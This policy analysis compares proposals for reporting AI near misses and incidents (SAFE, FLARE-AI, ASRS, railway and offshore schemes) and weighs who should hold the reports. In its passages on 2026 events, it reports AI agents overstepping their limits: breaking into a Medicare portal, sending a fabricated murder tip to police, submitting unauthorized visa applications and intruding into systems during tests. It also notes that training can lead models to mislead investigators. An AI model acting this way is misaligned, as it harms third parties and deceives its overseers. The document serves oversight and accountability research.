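Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The forum has used this information to write guidance and assemble test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It reports concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no figures and describes no particular fix. It is therefore hard to judge how much the companies share, or whether they would have found the same problems without help.

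Near misses are not one of the three categories, though some would qualify indirectly. Suppose one of the six companies ran the agent that tried to reach an outside server. It could share the discovery that its model seeks computing power without being told to, since autonomy is a capability of concern. It could probably also share a security flaw that the agent exploited. But the agreement doesn't obviously cover the kind of detail that makes near-miss reports in aviation so useful, such as an engineer's failure to act on earlier alerts, or the luck of having a firewall rule that someone had added for another reason.

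The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses belong in a channel like this. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it argued that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and precursors better than a legal duty does. It reasoned that a duty with too broad a trigger would overwhelm officials with minor reports and make companies less willing to volunteer early warnings. The forum's members would have to comply with a broader duty, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They could strengthen the argument considerably by adding near misses to their own agreement.

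At present, the lessons mostly stay among the six signatories. The forum publishes some general guidance, plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, and is exploring ways to share with governments. A company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers would not hear about a problem that one of the six reported under the agreement.

### The planned federal centre

The US government has proposed a channel with a similar purpose. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Companies in many industries already use ISACs to warn each other about cyberattacks.

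The centre does not seem to have become an important channel by June 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee by the forum's executive director, lists the existing channels as the developers' private arrangements with government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the forum's agreement, and the established ISACs. It does not mention an AI centre. This omission is only indirect evidence, and the government may have made progress since. Meserole also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share.

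Even a fully working centre might not collect many near misses. The plan describes it as a place to share threats, and a company whose own agent misbehaved during a routine task may not think of that as a threat.

### SAFE beside ASRS

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's aviation system as an example of what SAFE could do for AI. Both systems emphasize confidentiality and learning without blame, but they differ in most other respects.

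| Feature | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Mostly organisations, with independent researchers also able to join |
| Is reporting voluntary? | Yes, for every report | Joining is voluntary, but members must report listed events |
| Who holds the reports | NASA | An exchange that the industry sets up, with independent governance |
| What it covers | Near misses and other safety problems, but not accidents or crimes | AI security incidents, including harmful ones, and certain near misses |
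| Evidence | The reporter's account, and sometimes a phone call | Detailed technical records |
| Protection from regulators | A ban on using the report, and often a waiver of penalties | None |
| What the public gets | A database of de-identified reports and a monthly bulletin | Recommendations and some company reports, where appropriate |
| Role of government | Runs and pays for the system | Observes |

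Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows the aviation reporting system, in which flight-recorder data helps investigators. This mixes up two parts of aviation safety. Accident investigators use flight recorders, while ASRS relies on the reporter's own account. SAFE's use of evidence is closer to that of an accident investigation.

Logs could make an AI exchange more reliable than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), because they record exactly which commands an agent sent, whereas a pilot may misremember a radio call. The same detail makes a report harder to anonymise. ASRS can remove an airport's name and keep most of the story, but thousands of lines of an agent's activity might identify the developer even after staff had removed every name.

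SAFE's members would also take a bigger legal risk than pilots do. Under the draft, as quoted in the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so evidence that a member preserves could be used in a case against it.

Logs may also show that an engineer dismissed an alert without showing the reason, such as forty false alarms that morning. ASRS gets this kind of explanation directly from the person involved. In SAFE it would usually have to come through the company, which might prefer to leave it out.

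### Accascina's criticism

Accascina thought the comparison with aviation was sound, but that SAFE lacked the most important feature of aviation's system, a public, non-commercial custodian like NASA. He also found no mention of an international public institution in the draft. The later move to the Linux Foundation reduces NVIDIA's control, but the foundation is not a public body.

Accascina is also concerned about how SAFE would affect people who are not members. If the exchange succeeds, it will decide in practice what counts as an AI incident and which evidence matters. Accascina, who previously worked on technology for the United Nations, compared this with the management of internet names and addresses, which the US government began handing to the private sector in 1998 in a process that produced the organisation ICANN. He wrote that private leadership was fast and competent, but that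 ICANN did not gain the international legitimacy its role required until 2016. He wants SAFE to involve a wider range of countries and institutions before its pilot phase, because its categories and working relationships will be hard to change afterwards.

The article's title, *Safe for Whom?*, refers to a second worry. The draft allows SAFE to withhold findings for safety reasons, and companies could come to treat embarrassment as one. Developers outside the exchange would then keep making mistakes that its members already understood. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company concerned could point out specific dangers but would not alone decide whether publication was safe.

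This second proposal would be fairly easy to adopt. SAFE already plans to publish recommendations, so it would mainly need to require someone other than the affected company to approve any decision to withhold one. The proposal on institutions is less complete. Accascina would let bodies such as the OECD and the UN's new scientific panel on AI help define incidents, design tests and distribute lessons, without seeing confidential reports or having a veto. This would make SAFE more representative, but it would not address his criticism that there is no public custodian, because an industry exchange would still hold the reports.

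Accascina replied to Flores that a common system of record would be better than none, which is a reasonable case for starting one. A shared record might be useful even if some companies don't join, since one company's report can prompt another to check its logs. But a company that wants to keep a near miss to itself can decline to join, and SAFE would have no leverage over it.

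## The case for open reporting by deployers, users and researchers

A developer that stays out of SAFE can hide its near misses from other developers, but people outside the company may still know about some of them. In the payment example, the clerk and the bank both know that an agent tried to pay a supplier twice, but the model's developer may never hear of it. Supporters of open reporting want people like the clerk to have somewhere to report what they know. CSET, for instance, recommended giving any member of the public an easy way to report to an independent body. Supporters also want the lessons to reach people outside the industry, including those a failure could hurt.

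The argument for letting more people report is that many failures depend on how people use a model. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that such risks may appear only after release, which limits what earlier testing can catch. For example, a developer testing a payment agent would have to guess that some customer had given it a login that can release money, while the customer could check this directly.

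The argument for letting more people read the reports is that those who bear the harm rarely decide what is disclosed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80 percent. The paper also cites evidence that publicity changes behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. Both examples involve failures that had already happened, so they support publishing near misses only indirectly. The EU's AI Act doesn't require public reporting even of serious incidents, which providers of high-risk systems report to the authorities.

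### Databases built from the news

Two existing public databases are meant to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026 (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles that describe the same event. It is mostly automated and was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025 (Anti-Corruption Report, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*). Allmendinger and colleagues combined these two with a third database, removed duplicates and events without harm, and were left with 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor.

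Near misses seldom get into either database because both depend on the press. As Chincholikar and Chawla explain, the AI Incident Database records an event only after it attracts public attention, so the database does not systematically include internal failures or problems a company fixed quietly. Both databases accept reports of hazards, but a person who saw a hazard would have to know that the databases existed and decide to report it.

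The OECD has also worked on a common reporting framework, so that countries and databases can describe incidents in the same terms. Its format has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. If the clerk and the model's developer both used it, an analyst could compare their accounts of the payment fairly easily, but the shared format does not give either of them a reason to report.

### What companies told their investors

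US securities law is one of the few laws that require companies to publicly disclose AI risks. A listed company must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether real failures reach investors this way. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for most of the matches. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident:

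| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence of it, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

A later check of the three legal cases moved one into the top row, which would make the total five. Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had cost them a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its driverless-car unit, Cruise.

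This does not mean the companies broke the law, because most of the incidents may not have mattered to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search company blogs or press releases, where companies may have said more. They left out private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample of 1,901 incidents, of which companies had reported fewer than 2 percent. For half the incidents, the company had not disclosed even the type of risk involved, either before the event or in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The two studies share a database, so their findings are not fully independent. Still, companies that rarely tell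 investors about failures already in the news are unlikely to volunteer near misses that nobody else has seen.

### FLARE-AI

A clerk who wanted to report the payment agent would first have to work out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

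The audit also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when competitors' models could have the same weakness. A researcher who wants to warn everyone therefore has to fill in a separate form for each organisation. For a dozen organisations, this could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

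FLARE-AI, an open-source web form released in mid-2026, is designed to let a reporter reach several existing reporting systems with one submission. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form accepts reports of any flaw in a general-purpose AI system, whether or not the flaw has caused harm, so near misses qualify.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the authorities and accepts nothing further, because possessing or submitting the material can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory.

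FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. It uses the name of the affected model to suggest recipients, such as the developer, security coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report to each chosen recipient by email or directly to the recipient's software. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

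Most of this routing does not work yet. Zhu and colleagues describe the current version as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Security researchers tested early prototypes with real flaws they had already found, and this led to fixes such as clearer terms and an "unknown" option. No evidence yet shows whether the form leads people to report more.

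The payment example also shows a limit of the design. The clerk's report would go to the model's developer, but the developer cannot change the login that the firm gave its agent. Other firms with similar agents most need the warning, and they would see it only if one of the databases published it. Since FLARE-AI keeps no reports, it would be up to the recipients to notice if forty firms made the same mistake.

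### Models that no frontier developer oversees

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what it does or notice when something goes wrong. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act overlooks this problem. The law selects models by how much money and computing power went into training them, which does not account for what a cheaper model can do when someone gives it tools.

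In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. This one adapted its strategy as it spread. The example worries Matias and Zhang most, more than the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. If someone released such a worm, no frontier developer's logs would contain any trace of it.

Matias and Zhang would regulate according to how autonomously a system acts, where people deploy it and what tools it can use. They would extend reporting to the whole supply chain, presumably including companies that adapt, host or use a model. They want strong rules on conflicts of interest, and they want reporting to cost less because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid it. They also raise a problem for every AI reporting proposal, which is that reinforcement learning, which trains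 models by rewarding results, can give a model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. There is no reliable way to minimise this, so an investigator cannot treat an agent's own explanation of a near miss the way ASRS treats a pilot's.

If the firm in the payment example ran an open-weight model on its own server, only the firm and its bank could report what happened. This is a good reason to include deployers, but many would be poor at noticing problems. People had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and a small firm with one of these tools probably has nobody watching its logs. The author of a worm will not report it, so a reporting system would have to rely on its victims to do so.

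### Who noticed in 2026

The publicly known events of 2026 are a rough test of whether outsiders notice what developers miss.

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using documents the government tabled in parliament.

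The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Anthropic had a model complete tasks on random websites. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model invented an eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Another Anthropic test sent the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The table also includes the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic dates the earliest of these incidents to April.

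| Event | Who found it | Days to notice | Further days to tell those affected | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | At most 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic, reviewing test transcripts | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| First visa application, May | Anthropic, reviewing test transcripts | Unclear | Unclear | About 120–160 |
| Other visa applications, August | Anthropic, reviewing test transcripts | Unclear | Unclear | About 30–70 |
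| Earliest intrusion in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, April | Anthropic, reviewing test transcripts | About 85–115 | About 7, to the public | About 90–120 |

In every row of the table, the developer found the event in its own records, usually months late. This counts against the claim that outsiders see what developers miss. Outsiders did notice some events first in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI came forward, as Arnold and Llerena recount, and independent researchers found the activity at RubyGems. But these outsiders had security skills and were looking for intruders, and the staff of a police tip line have no particular reason to look for AI agents. The table is also skewed, because it cannot include events that nobody has found, or that a user noticed but had nowhere to report.

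The record better supports giving outsiders material to read. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, and that review led to every discovery in the table except the Medicare breach.

Telling the people affected can also reveal information that the developer lacks. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip, officers found that the email announcing it was still in a spam folder and that nobody had passed it to investigators, which Anthropic could not have learned from its own logs. ASRS analysts look for this kind of detail when they ask what kept a near miss from becoming an accident.

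Both companies were slow to tell those affected. Anthropic shut down the test on the day it found the tip but took nine more days to inform the police, who called the overall delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

The government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting system needs somebody to receive reports and recognise the urgent ones. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in late September and said that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also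 criticised OpenAI's response, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

Anthropic's disclosures prompted the White House's October reporting requirement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The requirement should help the government hear about incidents sooner, but it does not by itself give the public or other developers anything to learn from.

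### A public register for Australia

In August 2026, the behavioural scientist Tsipursky proposed in *AI near misses* that Australia set up a public register of near misses. Tsipursky defines a near miss as a dangerous, unfair or materially incorrect result that a person, a safeguard or chance stops from causing its full harm. For example, a benefits system might wrongly flag hundreds of applications before staff step in.

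The register would leave out minor errors. An event would qualify if it revealed a recurring fault, threatened an important right or service, affected many people, or exposed a weakness that could later cause serious harm. Each public entry would give the system's purpose, the type of organisation using it, what failed, how somebody found out, what prevented greater harm, and what the organisation changed. It would also state whether the system was still in use and whether the failure had happened again. ASRS cannot follow up with its reporters to learn this.

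Regulators could receive fuller reports in confidence. Australia's new AI Safety Institute could run the register, starting with government agencies' systems and other high-impact systems. Organisations that reported promptly and fixed the problem would get credit, while those that hid evidence or kept using a system they knew to be faulty would face stronger consequences.

When the article appeared on 8 August, the Medicare breach was seven weeks old and the Australian government did not know about it. The register might not have helped, because it would collect organisations' reports of failures in AI systems they use, and Services Australia was the target of someone else's agent. The register would be more useful if it also took reports from organisations affected by outside agents and from the developers of those agents.

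### Noise, false reports and exploitable flaws

An open channel will attract many useless reports, such as complaints about ordinary wrong answers. FLARE-AI would accept everything and sort it with its opening questions, while Tsipursky would set a threshold. A custodian could combine the two approaches by letting anyone submit a report but publishing only the serious ones. Someone would still have to read every submission, and neither proposal includes a budget for this.

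Sending one report to several recipients will also produce duplicates, and each recipient may investigate the same flaw separately. A standard format should make the copies easier to match. Separate reports of one event can still be useful, since the clerk would describe how the agent got around the approval rule and the bank would describe the check that stopped the payment.

Deliberately false reports are harder to deal with. A competitor could invent a near miss to embarrass a company, and Longpre and colleagues warn that people could abuse FLARE-AI's distribution system unless it has proper access controls. The Philadelphia tip shows how easily a model can produce a plausible witness statement, and a form for AI incidents would be as open to false reports as a form for murder tips. A custodian could require reporters to give their names in confidence, treat each report as a lead until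 someone had checked it against logs, and let the company correct factual errors before publication. Requiring names would deter some honest people, particularly employees who fear for their jobs.

The most serious objection is that a detailed report can show an attacker how to repeat what the agent did. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers, and not storing reports avoids that risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and partly at their request. These omissions are reasonable, but they make it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's description of the real-world impact as "minimal".

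Accascina's rule for SAFE, that reports should stay confidential while lessons are made public, answers much of this objection, and ASRS already works this way. Accascina also points out in CircleID that AI development happens wherever people have model weights and computing power. So no exchange could include everyone who needs a lesson as a member, especially people who use open-weight models.

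In the case of the Medicare breach, the rule would let the custodian report that an agent on an ordinary research task had broken into a government server to get data it could not otherwise reach. The custodian could publish this once the agency had fixed the flaw, without naming the agency or OpenAI. Developers would learn most of what they needed, but many Australians would reasonably think they were entitled to know whose agent had broken in and that the server belonged to the agency responsible for Medicare.

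Aviation avoids this conflict by keeping names out of near-miss reports while the NTSB investigates accidents publicly. AI reporting could make a similar distinction. If an agent enters someone's system or submits something to them without permission, the developer would promptly tell them directly, and the public would learn who was involved once publication was safe. If a safeguard stops the agent first, the names would stay confidential and only the lesson would be published.

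The Medicare case included both kinds of event. The break-in at Services Australia would become public, with names. The agent's earlier failed attempt at the other agency would appear only as an anonymous lesson, although that agency should still hear about it privately so it knows which defences to keep.

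## Who should hold the reports

If the Medicare breach had gone through a reporting system, the system's custodian would have had to warn Services Australia, decide when it was safe to publish, and keep the second agency's name out of the public account. Supporters of the four approaches want different things from a custodian. Those who favour a confidential channel want it to have no power to punish and clear legal authority to keep secrets. Those who favour compulsory reporting want officials who can demand a developer's logs. The companies behind SAFE emphasise technical skill, because the custodian would have to interpret thousands of agent actions. Advocates of open reporting want it to have a duty to publish the lessons.

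One body could have the skill, the secrecy and the duty to publish, but it is harder to add the power to punish, as the FAA found in 1975 when it collected reports itself. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would still give that power to the body that receives the reports. AI companies would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then investigate and demand stronger security from other developers. This makes sense for an emergency, when speed matters more than a frank account of who ignored which alert. A near miss is usually over by the time anyone reports it, so the report is useful mainly for that frank account.

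### What nine industries chose

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim looked at how other fields handle this choice in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and classified them by seven features. ASRS would fit their scheme roughly as follows:

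| Feature | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Individuals, to an agency that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger went | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident |
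| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and disclosure |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A country that wants both may need two systems. In its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguished information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority.

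Who should hold the reports depends largely on the system's goal. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and agencies without regulatory powers usually run the ones meant for learning. Reporters place more trust in an agency that cannot punish them. Wei and Heim also point out that a regulator may prefer not to hear about near misses, since a large number of them could suggest that it is doing its job badly. An agency that had tested a model before release might likewise prefer not to hear that the model was misbehaving.

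Regulators also have some advantages. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Companies probably tightened their security to avoid having to report. In states that exempted encrypted data, some companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13 percent in states that closed this loophole. An attorney general can therefore get useful results from compulsory reports, at least when the harm has already happened and the victims can complain.

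People will also tell a regulator about some events that did no harm. Another study in the review estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A pilot who hits a goose has broken no rule, so it probably matters little who holds the report. Some AI near misses are also blameless, such as when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen. But in others, an engineer gave the agent too much access or switched off an alarm, and that engineer would care a great deal about who reads the report.

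Wei and Heim chose industries for their well-developed reporting and looked for common practices. Their review can show that industries tend to give learning systems to non-regulators, but not how many more reports those systems receive as a result.

### American railways

The railways provide the closest test of whether NASA's success would carry over to another field. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) modeled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on ASRS. Pilot projects began in 2007. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistical agency, held the first reports, and NASA later took over.

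NASA handles a railway worker's report much as it does a pilot's, but then sends the edited report to a review team at the worker's own railway. The team, made up of managers, union representatives and FRA staff, looks for causes and recommends changes. The people who can fix the problem therefore learn of it much faster than they would through a public database.

A railway worker can use C3RS only if the railway has joined, whereas a pilot can write to ASRS without asking the airline. Wei and Heim, citing the Government Accountability Office, report that 23 of about 800 US railways, or roughly 3 percent, took part in 2022. Some had left because they thought the scheme ineffective. Railways differ in size, so the share of workers who could report may have been quite different. After the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight companies said they would join.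 Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, started a pilot scheme the next year.

A federal evaluation of the first pilot sites, published in 2019, reported improvements in safety. But the sites had volunteered, and railways willing to try such a scheme may already have been improving. Every site used a custodian with no power to punish, so the evaluation could not show what would have happened if the FRA had held the reports.

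NASA ran both systems, yet C3RS struggled to get railways to sign up, which shows that a trusted custodian is not enough to secure participation. This is a reason to let AI engineers report without their employer's agreement. The custodian would then have less help from the company in working out what happened, but it would still have the report.

### Offshore oil and gas

SafeOCS covers oil and gas operations in US federal waters. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulates these operations, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics holds the reports. A secrecy law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, allows the statistical agency to use the reports only for statistical purposes, unless the company that supplied them consents to another use. The regulator cannot obtain a company's report from the agency to build a case. An agency employee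 who knowingly discloses identifiable information faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

SafeOCS takes voluntary reports of near misses. Since 2016 it has also received some compulsory reports of equipment failures, such as faults in the blowout preventers that seal a well in an emergency. Companies can therefore be required to report to a body that cannot punish them for what they report. This combination would be useful for AI because the companies with the most to hide could not opt out, and they would have less reason to have their lawyers remove the useful details from a report.

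The agency's annual reports describe which components failed and why, which helps engineers choose and maintain equipment. The reports cannot show whether the secrecy made companies more candid, because no similar group of companies reported the same failures directly to the regulator. They also do not show how many near misses companies left out of the voluntary part.

A statistical law would fit AI less well if only a few companies train the most capable models, because a summary such as "one agent escaped during a hacking test" may be enough to identify the company. The agency would then have to publish something vaguer or get the company's consent. It would also sometimes need to urgently warn someone, such as the owner of a server that an agent had tried to enter. Congress would have to write an exception for these warnings, narrow enough that a regulator could not use it to obtain the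 whole report.

### European aviation

Regulation 376/2014, which has applied across the EU since 15 November 2015, combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other aviation workers must report listed types of occurrence, many of which hurt nobody, within 72 hours. An organisation that receives such a report has another 72 hours to pass it to the national authority. Anyone can report other dangers voluntarily.

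The organisation must also analyse the event. If it finds a real or potential safety risk, it sends the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Without such deadlines, a railway or an AI developer could easily collect reports of close calls and do nothing about them.

Europe offers the main alternative to the NASA model. Each European country may choose its aviation regulator, its accident investigator or another independent body to collect reports. The law limits how authorities can use the reports, so even a regulator that collects them is not entirely free to act on them.

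It is hard to measure how well this works because the regulation took effect everywhere at once, so no EU country can serve as a comparison. A rise in reports after 2015 would partly reflect the new duty to report. Researchers could compare countries with different custodians, but those countries also differ in the size of their airlines, the strength of their unions and how readily prosecutors pursue pilots. The scheme shows that a regulator can run a large near-miss system, but not how many reports go unfiled because a regulator runs it.

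### Seven candidates for AI

No existing body has NASA's mixture of distance from enforcement and experience with confidential reports, except NASA itself, which has little connection with frontier AI. The likely candidates have other roles that could affect whether people trust them:

| Candidate | Enforces? | Investigates? | Buys AI? | Gathers intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI centre | No | Tests models, but cannot compel evidence | The Commerce Department does | No |
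| CISA | Would enforce a pending rule on cyberattacks | Yes, for cyberattacks | The Department of Homeland Security does | Another part of its department does |
| NSA | No | Studies cyber threats | Yes, as part of the Pentagon | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | The wider Commission does | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, the state attorney general does | Reviews reports | The state does | Collects information on cyber threats |
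| Independent non-profit | No | Only with consent | No | No |
| International body | No | Only with consent | No | No, but its member governments do |

**NIST's AI centre**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is the federal candidate whose position is closest to NASA's. It cannot fine a developer, and its staff know how the models work. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, the centre also tests models before release under a voluntary scheme. Its testers would learn a lot from near-miss reports, but a developer might worry that an honest report would lead to harder tests for its next model.

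The centre's independence is now less certain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers would need an assurance that political officials could not ask for a particular company's file, and no law currently gives them one. Congress could limit access to identified reports to a small staff at NIST and make it a crime for those staff to pass them on, much as the statistical law does for SafeOCS.

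**CISA.** The cybersecurity agency has more practice than NIST at receiving urgent reports, and it will soon have a compulsory reporting system. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* reported in July 2026 that the planned rule, under a 2022 law, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its September target for finalizing the rule, which was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). A new AI channel that depended on rulemaking could take just as long.

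CISA has added details from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its existing reporting form. The catalogue could help an analyst describe how an agent broke into a server, but it would help less in explaining why a firm gave its payment agent a login that could release money.

**NSA.** Few organisations could learn more than the NSA from a technical record of an AI agent's attempted break-in. But the agency's work covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, according to a press release (NSA, 2026). If an agent's near miss revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA could tell the software's maker, or it could want to use the flaw for spying. Even if it always chose disclosure, foreign companies and many engineers would have trouble believing it. The NSA could receive warnings about stolen model weights or foreign attackers without also collecting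 engineers' reports of their own mistakes.

**The EU AI Office.** The Office already receives serious incident reports from the largest developers, but it is a poor choice to hold voluntary near-miss reports because it can demand information and impose fines. A legal limit on how the Office may use the reports, like the one in European aviation, could address this, but the AI Act has none. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident. A separate investigator could examine the worst events, as in air accidents, and leave the Office to decide on penalties.

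**California's Office of Emergency Services.** Only the state attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53, so this office cannot. However, the law lets the office pass incident reports to other state agencies, so a developer could not rely on its reports being kept from enforcers. The office's main expertise is in disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It could be a reasonable place to send a 24-hour warning that people are in danger, but it would need new staff to interpret an agent's logs.

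**An independent non-profit** could hold the reports. It would have no power to fine companies and no intelligence role. Britain has used a charity for this in aviation for decades. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme that dates from 1982, belongs to a charitable trust. A non-profit could also hire outside civil service pay scales, which would help because expertise in advanced AI is still concentrated in a handful of companies, as the think tank CNAS (2025) argued.

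If developers paid for it, outsiders would reasonably ask whether it was hiding their failures. It could promise confidentiality by contract, but a court could still order it to hand over reports unless legislation protected them. It would also need the industry's cooperation. Wei and Heim observe that the existing independent AI incident databases lack this cooperation, while a long-running database of US dam failures draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

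The industry might instead set up its own body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit AI companies to create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also disciplined companies that broke its standards, it would have both a regulator's conflict of interest and the industry's.

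**An international body** could hold the reports, because near misses with the same cause can occur in any country where people run the same model. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent. It runs separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A UN advisory group called for a global AI incident reporting system in 2023, but nobody has built one.

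Secrecy would be a harder problem for an AI version. Governments treat leading AI models as a matter of national security, and the US government is unlikely to want American companies to send detailed accounts of their weaknesses to a body with Chinese officials on its board. National custodians could keep the original reports and send the international body only edited lessons. The international body could then publish a warning in a common format without knowing which company the original report came from.

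NIST's centre, if bound by a strict secrecy law, looks like the best of these candidates for voluntary reports in the United States, mainly because it already has technical staff and cannot issue fines. A non-profit would be better if the White House kept access to the centre's work. Compulsory reports of successful intrusions can go to a regulator, which needs to know who was responsible. A single office could receive all reports and forward them, so that reporters would not have to choose where to file. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for pollution spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. An AI office would need to tell people before they filed which kinds of report it would send to an enforcement agency.

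### The channel forming in Washington

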